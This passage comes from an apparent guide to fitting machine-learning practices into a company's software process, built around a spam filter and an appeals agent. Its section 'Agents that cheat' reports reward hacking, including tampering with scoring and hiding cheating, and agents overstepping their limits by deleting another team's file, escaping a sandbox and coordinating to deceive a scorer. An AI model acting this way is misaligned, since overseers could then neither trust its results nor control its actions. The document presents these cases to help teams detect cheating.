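The model agrees with staff on 184 replies, or 92%, but a grader that accepted every reply would agree on 180, or 90%. The model caught only eight of the 20 replies that staff rejected. The team should therefore measure agreement on good and bad replies separately, as it does with spam and legitimate messages.

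Anthropic suggests improving a grader by giving it clear criteria, using a separate call for each criterion, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The appeals team could use one call to judge whether the stated reason is true and another to judge whether the reply reveals private information. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to model graders with criteria written by its product team, and still periodically checks them against human grading.

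Graders written in code need checking too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks. One grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and other tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these problems and ran the model in less restrictive software, its score rose to 95%.

### Which of Zinkevich's rules still apply

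Most of Zinkevich's advice about managing a project survives the move to a rented model, while most of his advice about features doesn't.

| Rules | Subject | For the appeals agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Launch without a model, measure first, replace tangled rules | Carry over |
| 4–5 | Keep the first model simple, test the infrastructure | Carry over, though the simple first version may use a very large model |
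| 6 | Beware of data lost in copied pipelines | Carries over to copied prompts and tools |
| 7 | Turn hand-written rules into features | Rewrite: turn them into instructions or guardrails |
| 8–10 | Watch freshness, check before release, catch silent failures | Rewrite: the supplier can also change the model |
| 11, 22 | Give features owners and delete unused ones | Rewrite for tools and instructions |
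| 12–13 | Choose a simple objective | Rewrite: the team trains nothing, so it chooses graders |
| 14 | Start with an interpretable model | Lapses; transcripts are a partial substitute |
| 15–16 | Separate policy from prediction, plan to iterate | Carry over |
| 17–21 | Build and combine features | Lapse |
| 23–27 | Study users, compare versions, learn from errors | Carry over |
| 28, 34 | Watch for feedback, hold out some traffic | Rewrite: have people decide a random share of appeals |
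| 29, 31–32, 37 | Prevent and measure skew | Rewrite |
| 30 | Weight sampled training data | Lapses for training, but helps when sampling logs |
| 33 | Test on later data | Rewrite: use cases from after the supplier's training |
| 35–36 | Correct for ranking effects | Lapse |
| 38–39 | Revisit objectives, weigh several metrics at launch | Carry over |
| 40–43 | Refine a mature system | Mostly lapse |

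The first three rules still apply to agents, and so does the advice to use baselines. The team should compare the agent with the staff who handle appeals now, and with a single model call, before adopting a longer process.

Skew now means a difference between the agent's evals and its actual use. For example, staff may write test appeals in complete sentences, while real senders write "why blocked??" and attach a screenshot. Anthropic recommends that the agent work roughly the same way in the eval as in the product, and that every trial start from a clean environment. The data behind the tools can also change. If a sender had no complaints on Monday and 40 by Friday, an agent that reviews Monday's appeal on Friday will see different evidence than it would have on Monday. The team can apply Rule 29 by saving what each tool returned at the time.

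Rollback takes more preparation here than it does for the filter. The team can save old instructions and tools, but it can return to an old model only while the supplier still offers it. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the team should use one and run its evals before moving to another. Anthropic says that teams with evals can upgrade in days, while those without face weeks of testing. Anthropic's two guides and OpenAI's don't explain what to do when a supplier withdraws a model. The appeals team could keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from another supplier, and have enough staff to take over urgent appeals.

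A rollback also does not undo the agent's past actions. If a faulty version exempted 30 spammers from the filter, the team needs a log of those exemptions so that it can cancel them.

### When passing a test proves little

SWE-bench Verified was once a standard test for coding models, and its history shows how a rising score can mislead. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

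OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others checked for features that the report didn't describe. A model that solved all the other problems in the benchmark but none of these 82 would score about 84%, barely above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

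Some models' training data had also included the answers. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added to the software around that time.

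OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had presented the rise from 40% to over 80% on this test as a year's progress in its guide to evals, though it warned that the test was close to saturation. Experienced companies can therefore misjudge a test for some time.

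The appeals team is in a better position because its cases are private. To keep them private, it should check whether its contract lets the supplier train on customers' data. Staff should also review failed trials, in case the grader wrongly failed the agent.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test by taking a shortcut that defeats the test's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby data, and tampering with the functions that calculate the score. If the appeals team scores an agent on how many appeals it closes within two days, the agent could get a perfect score by closing every appeal without reading it.

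The tendency varies greatly between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

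Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance. Versions from the same supplier also differ. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, so the appeals team should test for cheating again whenever it changes models. The team should also consider other risks, such as instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting these, which matters a great deal for an agent that reads spammers' appeals.

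Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Reading the models' written reasoning did not catch every case either. The institute cautions that such behaviour doesn't show a human-like intention to deceive.

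Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A stern warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. These were hacking tasks, which reward finding a way around obstacles, so the rates may be lower in ordinary office work.

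Reading transcripts works better, and a model can do much of the reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as test files they could edit, and checked detection methods against human review. A model grader was highly effective in clear cases, while additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly. NIST built a tool that searches old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

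Agents can also cheat together. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

The guides cover these problems unevenly. Anthropic's guide to evals tells teams to make graders hard to cheat and to isolate each trial, because the company had seen its own model gain an advantage by reading records of earlier attempts. It also advises against trusting any score until someone has examined the eval and read some transcripts. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* urges evaluators to search for cheating actively. OpenAI's practical guide has no advice on agents that cheat on evals, and its guardrails mainly address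 harmful requests and unsuitable replies.

None of the three company guides discusses agents that help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face is one more reason to start with a single agent, as OpenAI advises. If the messaging company later uses several agents, it should stop them from exchanging messages or reading one another's transcripts unless the work requires it. It should also keep the scoring program and its records where no agent can change them, and have staff review a random sample of closed appeals every week.

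## Fitting the rules into a conventional software process

The messaging company's engineers already follow a software process in which they agree on requirements, design a change, write the code, review and test it, and release it with the next version of the app. The filter and the appeals agent are parts of that app, so their teams can't set their own schedule. For each machine learning rule, they have to decide who will follow it and at which step of the process.

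### Traditional, modified and new practices

Serban and colleagues labelled each of their 29 practices by how far it departs from ordinary software engineering. Six are traditional practices that apply to any software, such as continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests the product whenever somebody merges a change. Eight are modified versions of familiar practices. For example, engineers have long kept every version of their code, and machine learning teams also keep every version of their data, models and settings. The other fifteen, such as controlling how people label data, are new.

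The three types are spread very unevenly across the catalogue.

| Area | Traditional | Modified | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Training | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Deployment | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Team | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five data practices are new, so a conventional process does not already provide for them, while the coding and teamwork practices need no change.

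A manager shouldn't take the proportions too literally. Serban and colleagues chose to add the six traditional practices themselves, so that number doesn't measure how much ordinary engineering a team needs. Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers count deleting unused features and monitoring a live model as new, although programmers have always deleted unused code and most online services already have somebody watching for crashes.

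### From requirements to retirement

The filter's team might fit the rules into its process like this.

| Stage | Fits unchanged | Changes an existing step | Needs a new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Interview users | State targets as rates, such as blocking at most 2% of legitimate messages | Choose an objective for training |
| Design | Keep the first version simple (Rule 4) | Give each feature an owner (Rule 11) | Plan the 1% of traffic that stays unfiltered (Rule 34) |
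| Coding | Continuous integration | Review training scripts; keep versions of data | Collect and label messages |
| Verification | Regression tests on ordinary code | Test the code that computes features | Test on later messages (Rule 33) |
| Release | Release in stages | Roll back the model and its threshold together | Measure training-serving skew (Rule 37) |
| Maintenance | Keep an engineer on call | Send alerts about data as well as crashes | Retrain the model |
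| Retirement | Switch off the servers | Find other teams that use the filter's scores | Delete the training data |

The steps that change for machine learning are easy to get wrong because they look familiar. A reviewer who approves ten changed lines in a training script may not notice that the team has also replaced last month's training messages with this month's. The team could require every change to list the data version and the results for each slice of the data, so that the reviewer can check them.

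The new steps need people and time that nobody has budgeted for. Labelling, for example, would keep seven people busy full time, and because it never finishes, the company has to staff it permanently rather than treat it as a one-off task. The company should plan for the unfiltered traffic at the design stage because it changes how the service delivers messages and may need approval from the privacy team.

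A team can also adapt the conventional steps at the requirements stage. *DIP-AI* (Martins, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) draws on international standards for software and AI to provide a form for exploring a problem before a project starts. The business owner first describes the organisation and its difficulties. Someone who knows the subject then helps to rank the problems before anyone proposes a model, and a data scientist identifies which involve data and checks whether an AI solution is feasible.

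Participants in one real project found the form useful but wanted more help applying it. Their industrial partner later put the resulting product into use. Without a comparison project, it's impossible to tell how much the form contributed.

### Process models

A process model sets out the stages of the work and their order. The one Amershi and colleagues described at Microsoft in 2019 has nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Four of these prepare data and features, which a conventional plan might treat as a single item. The team may also have to return to any earlier stage after evaluation or monitoring. For example, if the filter starts missing a new kind of scam, the team may have to collect more messages or redefine spam.

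The workflow covers the model's development but not the rest of the product, such as the screen where recipients restore blocked messages. It also has no obvious place for practices that apply throughout a project. For *On Using Information Retrieval to Recommend Machine Learning Good Practices* (2023), Cabra-Acela and Linares-Vásquez built a search tool for 150 practices and sorted them by Microsoft's nine stages. They had to add a tenth group, "support tasks", for practices that support one or more of the others.

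CRISP-ML(Q), from 2021, adapts CRISP-DM, a process for data mining. It combines business understanding and data understanding into one phase, so a team finds out whether it has suitable data while it can still change its goals. It also adds a final phase for monitoring and maintenance. The Q stands for quality assurance. For each task, the team identifies what could go wrong and chooses a way to reduce that risk.

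Google Cloud describes three levels of automation. At level 0, data scientists train a model by hand and give it to engineers to deploy. At level 1, the team deploys the whole training pipeline, so the product can retrain its model automatically. At level 2, the team also automates building, testing and releasing changes to the pipeline. A spam filter that needs daily updates should be at level 1 or above. For a model that changes once a year, level 0 may be enough if more than one person knows how to retrain it.

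### What ISO/IEC 5338 reuses, changes and adds

ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), is the most complete attempt to fit AI into conventional engineering. It extends two existing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems. Of its 33 processes, 30 come from those standards.

| Type | Examples | What the filter's team would do |
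|---|---|---|
| Reused | Life cycle model management; infrastructure management | Follow the company's existing procedure |
| Modified | Acquisition; human resources; project planning | Follow it with extra points for AI |
| New | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; continuous validation | Set up a procedure |

Only the three new processes have no counterpart in the existing standards. Knowledge acquisition means collecting and recording what people know about the subject. It matters most for models that people write by hand, such as the rules the messaging company used before its filter. AI data engineering means acquiring and preparing data, and continuous validation means testing a model after release. ISO recommends continuous validation even for a model that doesn't keep learning, because the data can change or something can break.

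ISO reuses two of the standard's first ten processes exactly and modifies the other eight. For seven of those eight, it adds no tasks and only lists points to consider. The exception is acquisition, which ISO extends to buying data. ISO warns that contracts and acceptance tests for datasets are very difficult to formalise. The messaging company would have this problem if it bought labelled spam from another firm, because the two companies might disagree about whether newsletters count as spam.

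In *ISO 5338 AI systems standard*, van der Veer (2024) explains that training a model has no separate process and is part of the existing implementation process, where programmers write code. Retraining belongs to maintenance, testing before release to verification, and deployment to a process called transition. Van der Veer works for Software Improvement Group, which took part in work on the standard and sells assessments based on it. His explanation is still useful to the filter's team, because it lets the company treat a trained model as one more component instead of creating a separate department for models.

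ISO also has a process for disposal, so on retiring a model the conventional process is more complete than the machine learning rules.

A company conforms to the standard if it carries out every process, activity and task, or documents why one isn't relevant. This would prevent the filter's team from skipping continuous validation without giving a reason. It could also produce a lot of paperwork, and the light modifications leave room for argument about what the company has to do. In comments published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, one reviewer objected to the statement, repeated in 19 places, that a process has no additional tasks. The reviewer argued that the points listed afterwards are tasks and that ISO should call them that.

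The standard is also less accessible than most machine learning rules. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for it, while Zinkevich's rules are free. A team also needs the two older standards to understand the newer one.

### Where the fit is still poor

An engineer can usually estimate how long a new settings screen will take. It's much harder to say when the filter will stop blocking appointment reminders, because that depends on which idea works. If each idea takes a week to test and has a one-in-four chance of working, the team will need four weeks on average, but there is a 10% chance (0.75⁸) that nothing will have worked after eight.

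ISO acknowledges this and tells project managers to allow some flexibility when planning the creation of a model. The reviewer in India complained that ISO only asks for an exception and doesn't say what to plan. One answer is to plan the time instead of the result, for example by allowing five days to test an idea and requiring a short written report whether or not it works. ISO recommends documenting experiments so that nobody has to repeat them.

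Changes to a model are also hard to isolate. Suppose one engineer adds a feature to a spam filter for how recently the web address in a message was registered, and another adds one for how many people received the same link. Tested separately, each feature helps the filter stop 1,000 more spam messages a day. In ordinary software, merging two compatible changes normally gives the full benefit of both. Here, the merged filter might stop only 1,200 more, because scam messages with new addresses also tend to have many recipients. It may also block legitimate messages that neither version blocked. The team therefore has to retrain and test the filter again after merging, even if both changes have already passed their own tests.

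Hand-overs between data scientists and engineers also cause trouble, especially at Google Cloud's level 0. A data scientist may deliver a trained filter with a page of notes, and an engineer then rewrites the link counter for the live service. If the notes omit the fact that the training code expands shortened links before counting them, the result will be training-serving skew.

There is little evidence on how common such problems are. Martins and colleagues interviewed coordinators of AI innovation projects and found difficulties with communication and with combining technical and subject knowledge. *Beyond Models* (Mashmool, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studied a university course in which 26 students in seven groups built film recommendation systems. It attributed persistent difficulties, including trouble with early design decisions and data management, largely to uneven skills in machine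 learning and software engineering. Students don't represent experienced staff well, but companies also hire people trained in only one of the two fields.

The messaging company could reduce the problem by having data scientists hand over the whole pipeline, with its tests, instead of a finished model. An engineer should join before training starts, and the data scientist should share responsibility for the filter after release.

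### A definition of done for the filter

Many software teams keep a definition of done, a checklist that a change has to pass before it counts as finished. Most items, such as whether the tests pass, have a yes-or-no answer. A requirement that a spam filter block at most 2% of legitimate messages doesn't, because the team can only estimate the rate from a sample.

One day of unfiltered traffic contains about 9,500 legitimate messages, and 2% of those is 190. A filter whose true rate of blocking legitimate messages is exactly 2% would block more than 190 in about half of such samples, so if the team only compared the count with 190, whether that filter passed would depend largely on chance. A 95% Wilson interval gives three possible results.

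| Legitimate messages blocked, out of 9,500 | What the team knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 163 or fewer | The rate is probably below 2% | Accepts the filter |
| 164 to 216 | The sample is too small to tell | Collects more messages |
| 217 or more | The rate is probably above 2% | Rejects the filter |

Under pressure to release, a team might accept any result up to 216. A filter with a true rate of 2.2% would then pass about 70% of the time, and it would block 1,900 more legitimate messages a day than the limit allows. Retesting daily until the filter passes is also a poor solution, because each new sample gives a bad filter another chance to pass by luck. The team should decide in advance on one longer test. Eight days of unfiltered traffic contain about 76,000 legitimate messages, and the filter would pass if it blocked 1,444 or fewer of them (1.9%).

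For one release, the definition of done might be:

1. Another engineer has reviewed the code, and the unit and integration tests pass.
2. A single version number identifies the code, data, settings, trained weights and blocking threshold.
3. On one day of messages newer than its training data, the filter blocks at most 163 of 9,500 legitimate messages. If it blocks 164 to 216, the team runs the eight-day test once.
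4. On the same day's messages, it blocks at least 375 of the 500 spam messages.
5. In tests of the policy layer, it delivers every message from saved contacts and from registered clinics, schools and emergency services.
6. Somebody outside the team has read a sample of the messages that only one of the old and new filters blocks.
7. The filter has handled 1% of traffic for a full week without a serious alert, and an engineer has practised rolling it back.

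Item 3 is stricter than item 4. A sample of 500 spam messages gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a filter that blocks slightly less than 75% of spam could easily pass. The company can accept that risk because it also checks the spam target every month and because a missed appointment usually does more harm than an extra advertisement.

The original filter would probably fail. It blocks about 190 legitimate messages in a sample of this size, so it would go to the eight-day test and almost certainly block more than 1,444 there. The team could raise the blocking threshold so that the filter blocks fewer legitimate messages, but it would then catch less than 75% of the spam. To pass both items reliably, the team needs a filter that does better than required on both.

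This checklist is for changes to the filter's design. If the filter retrains every night, the team can't spend a week approving each nightly version, so it has to rely on its automatic limits for those.

### Security

Conventional software practice covers security better than the machine learning rules do. Zinkevich has no rule on protecting a model from tampering, and none of the original 29 SE4ML practices is specifically about security, though the project has since added one that is. Software companies can use NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, a set of practices meant to prevent security flaws, reduce the damage from any that get through, and address their causes. A company can add these practices to its existing development process. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026.

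NIST adapts version 1.1 to AI in a profile called *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The profile mainly covers powerful general-purpose models, but the filter's team would face many of the same risks if it built on a downloaded network.

| Part | Risk | What the filter's team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It comes from an unknown or untrusted source | Record the source and limit how many spam reports count from one account |
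| Trained weights | Somebody alters them | Sign the file and refuse to run an unsigned one |
| Downloaded model | It contains hidden code | Open it first on an isolated machine |
| Messages from users | Somebody writes them to manipulate a model | Limit what the appeals agent can do |

Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, so they might run harmful code undetected. They recommend that companies keep models, weights and pipelines in the same kind of secure storage as source code. In the messaging company, an engineer may need two approvals to change a line of the filter's code but none to replace its weights file. Anyone who replaced that file could let one spammer's messages through without changing the code.

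Version control only partly solves this problem. Booth and colleagues note that teams can track the code that defines a model, but its final weights exist only after training, and it's hard to track everything that went into them. They advise companies to secure what they can and document the rest.

Responsibility for a supplier's model is often unclear because one company may train it, another may build it into a product, and a third may buy the product. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each security practice to one of these companies and specifies how that company will show it has done the work. For the appeals agent, the contract could make the supplier responsible for protecting the weights and the messaging company responsible for the agent's permissions.

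The profile covers only cybersecurity and leaves out deployment, operation and most of data governance, so it doesn't replace the machine learning rules. It wouldn't help the team discover that its filter blocks more messages in one language than in another.

### Practices that are becoming duties

Some practices that companies once adopted voluntarily are becoming mandatory. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which probably don't include spam filters. Many of these requirements resemble items in the published rule sets.

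| Article of the Act | Requirement | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Microsoft's impact assessments |
| 10 | Data governance | Data tests and datasheets |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Model cards |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Saving the features used in live decisions (Rule 29) |
| 14 | Human oversight | Letting people review and undo decisions |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The ML Test Score and secure development |
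| 72 | Monitoring after release | The ML Test Score's monitoring tests |

The Act also has quality-management requirements. A certificate for a company's management system isn't enough to meet them, because the Act applies to each AI system separately. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a German start-up that already held two such certificates. Its products weren't high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare for the Act. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, eight members of the development team discussed 14 requirements from the Act.

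The team welcomed the logging requirement because it already wanted better records for investigating customers' complaints. One tool served both purposes. The team also found that its product already told users when they were dealing with AI. But the developers considered the benefits of the technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and saw formal risk management as work for auditors. Seven of the eight agreed that such requirements compete with product improvements for time and money.

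This was one small company, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as a researcher. Still, the result suggests that a company should attach each duty to work that developers already value. For example, the filter's team could use one log to investigate complaints, measure skew and give auditors evidence.

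## Whether teams follow the rules and whether the rules help

The messaging company now has far more recommended practices than it has time to follow. Before it spends months assigning feature owners or writing impact assessments, its managers will want to know whether other teams follow these practices and whether their products are better as a result. Surveys give a rough measure of adoption. There is much less evidence of benefits, and most of it comes from asking people who follow the rules whether the rules help.

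### What teams reported in 2020

For their 2020 paper, Serban and colleagues asked 313 practitioners how fully their teams followed the 29 practices in the SE4ML catalogue. Respondents chose one of four answers, from "not at all" to "completely". Their answers describe practice before large language models became widespread.

| Most adopted | Least adopted |
|---|---|
| 1. Capture the objective in a metric that is easy to measure | 29. Give each feature an owner and document its purpose |
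| 2. Share a clearly defined objective within the team | 28. Remove unused features |
| 3. Keep versions of data, models, settings and scripts | 27. Run automated regression tests |
| 4. Measure model quality continuously | 26. Automate the search for hyperparameters |
| 5. Write reusable scripts for cleaning data | 25. Enable shadow deployment |

A team can hardly train a model without an objective, and agreeing on one takes a few meetings. The least adopted practices need constant upkeep or advanced infrastructure. Feature ownership may also have come last because some teams had no hand-designed features. About 65% of respondents worked with text, images, video or sound, where deep networks usually learn the features themselves.

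Serban and colleagues also compared traditional, modified and new practices.

| Answer | New practices | Traditional practices | Modified practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completely" | 16.9% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| "Completely" or "mostly" | 50.0% | 47.8% | 42.0% |
| At least "partially" | 83.9% | 76.8% | 76.9% |

These differences are small, but adoption varied more among the traditional practices themselves. Shared development platforms and task backlogs ranked eighth and ninth, while tools that check code quality ranked 24th and regression tests 27th. Teams had therefore adopted software engineering's teamwork practices more widely than its testing practices. Tests of feature code, which are specific to machine learning, also ranked low, at 23rd.

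Larger teams reported more adoption, as did technology companies and respondents in North America. Research labs reported less, possibly because many only build prototypes. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and meetup groups. People who care about good engineering were probably more willing to answer, so adoption across the industry may have been lower than reported.

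### What later studies add

The 2021 follow-up on the 14 trustworthy-AI practices had far fewer respondents. Serban and colleagues received 103 answers in three months and kept 42 after removing incomplete replies and people outside machine learning teams. Reported adoption was low overall and lowest for security. Few teams had carried out risk assessments or outside audits, but more had established responsible-AI values or a process for deciding trade-offs. With 42 replies, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between practices could be due to chance.

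The researchers suspect that teams neglected security because the research on it was hard to apply. By then, attackers had broken every defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. That may explain some of the neglect, but the security practice also covered ordinary measures such as penetration testing, where a team hires someone to try to break in.

Interviews in 16 Finnish organisations, reported in *Practices and Infrastructures for Machine Learning Systems* (Muiruri, Lwakatare and colleagues, 2022), also found that some approaches were well established but that organisations still needed practices and tools for testing and monitoring. *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* found that many teams wrote reusable data-cleaning scripts, but that this had only a limited effect on reproducibility, the ability to get the same result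 again, so a practice's popularity is a poor guide to whether a team should adopt it next.

It is hard to say how much has changed since 2020, because the later studies used different questions and respondents. For example, the 2020 survey ranked monitoring 12th of 29 practices, which can't be compared with the percentages in Naveed and colleagues' 2025 survey. But testing and monitoring were patchy at the 36 Google teams interviewed for the ML Test Score, and they were still patchy in the studies of 2020 and 2022.

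### Do the practices predict better results?

Respondents to the 2020 survey also rated four effects: agility, software quality, team effectiveness and traceability (how easily a team can trace a live prediction back to its model and data). Serban and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict each effect from a few related practices. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a model accounts for. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

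| Effect | Linear model, fitted data | Linear model, held-out data | Random forest, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Software quality | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Team effectiveness | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Traceability | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The figures in the first column are too high, as the drop on held-out data shows. For agility and traceability, the set of practices also changed between the two analyses. The random forest's results are still impressive and support the claim that practices predict ratings, but they don't show that adopting a practice improves anything.

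The main difficulty is that the same person rated the practices and the effects in the same questionnaire. Some people are generous about their own team and some are harsh. Suppose each answer is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one being the respondent's general generosity and the other specific to the question. Suppose also that the practices have no effect at all. The average of six practice ratings then has a variance of 1 + 1/6, the effect rating has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, because they share only the generosity. So

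R² = 1² ÷ (7/6 × 2) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

Six useless practices would appear to explain 43% of the variation in quality. Mood may affect real respondents' answers more or less than in this example, and the survey provides no way to measure its effect.

Some of the questions also overlap. Team effectiveness means that experts with different skills collaborate efficiently, and one of the four practices used to predict it is to communicate and collaborate with team members from different disciplines, so those answers are almost certain to correlate strongly. Experience could also produce a correlation, because an experienced team may adopt more practices and write better software for other reasons. A team whose product already works well also has more time for documentation.

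Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived effects and did not establish that these match the actual ones. Their result for traceability is still easy to believe, because the most important practice for it was logging each live prediction with the model's version and input data. A team that does this can trace its predictions almost by definition. The practice ranked only 19th in adoption, so it is a sensible place for many teams to start.

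### Responsible-AI work inside companies

Research on responsible-AI guidelines is more extensive and more recent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review provides much evidence about what practitioners experience but little about which practices work.

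In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as part of their work, and one way they assessed fairness was through "water cooler conversations". Later studies found dedicated staff, set procedures for fairness testing, and some employees whose performance targets included documentation. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, but later participants were already adapting such tools to their own products.

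The studies recruited different people, so part of this trend may reflect who took part. The most convincing comparison in the review comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Practitioners' knowledge has not kept up with their awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack expertise or training. This leads them to misuse the tools. Some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A survey would count both groups as having adopted a fairness tool.

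More than 120 papers also describe a lack of organisational support. Responsible-AI teams are understaffed and often must meet deadlines set by the product teams whose work they are checking. Start-ups have an even harder time. More than 100 papers say that the guidance doesn't fit particular products or stages of work. For example, toolkits mostly evaluate a model's output and give little help with labelling or choosing features. These counts show how often researchers heard a complaint, so they don't measure the share of companies that have the problem.

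Practitioners told researchers what persuades their managers to pay for this work: lower effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. Each has drawbacks. Companies that act for the sake of reputation may stop at what looks good. Regulation can lead to what Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and documents that satisfy the rules without changing its products. Deng and colleagues recommend building the work into existing reviews and launch decisions, with named owners, staff and a way to escalate concerns. This advice is plausible, but it too comes mainly from interviews.

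Money and managers may be only part of the explanation. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who build or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone shares the goal. Ethical concerns still got lost, because people's professions shaped which problems they recognised. For example, developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in consensual sex work. An engineer may see this as a data quality problem, so it never reaches anyone responsible for ethics. The spam filter's team could likewise see labels from prejudiced spam reports as only a data quality problem.

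Only nine of the studies in the review included participants from Asia. Most of the reviewed studies examined older kinds of machine learning, so the findings may not carry over to teams that build on language models. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

### Few tools come with evidence that they work

If a guideline is too vague to follow, a team may turn to a more concrete tool, such as a checklist, template or piece of software. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 226 such tools. They found some sign that the makers of 82 tools (36.3%) had checked usability (whether people can use the tool) or effectiveness (whether using it brings the promised benefit).

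Even this figure is based on a loose definition of a check, which included hypothetical case studies. Model cards, for example, counted as checked because of two such case studies. But Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they may have missed later tests by other people.

The 82 checked tools cover some stages of a project much better than others. One tool can cover several stages.

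| Stage | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worthwhile | 17.1% |
| Formulating the problem | 32.9% |
| Collecting data | 50.0% |
| Processing data | 53.7% |
| Modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing that the system works | 47.6% |
| Validating it against criteria for release | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

About one in ten of the original 226 tools (22) both address monitoring and come with some evidence. Developers can use 78.0% of the checked tools, but organisational leaders can use only 18.3% and communities affected by AI only 9.8%. Most of the tools for affected communities help them only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

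The difference between usability and effectiveness matters to anyone choosing a tool. The filter's team might find a fairness dashboard pleasant and quick and look at it every Monday, so it would do well in a usability study, even if the filter still blocked 3.5% of legitimate messages in the minority language.

### Who gets consulted

Guidelines often tell companies to involve the people their systems affect. Kallina and colleagues compared this advice with practice. They reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and 26 of the organisations recommended involvement as a way to share power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of them through a paid research platform, and interviewed ten.

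| Group | System affects them | Company involved them |
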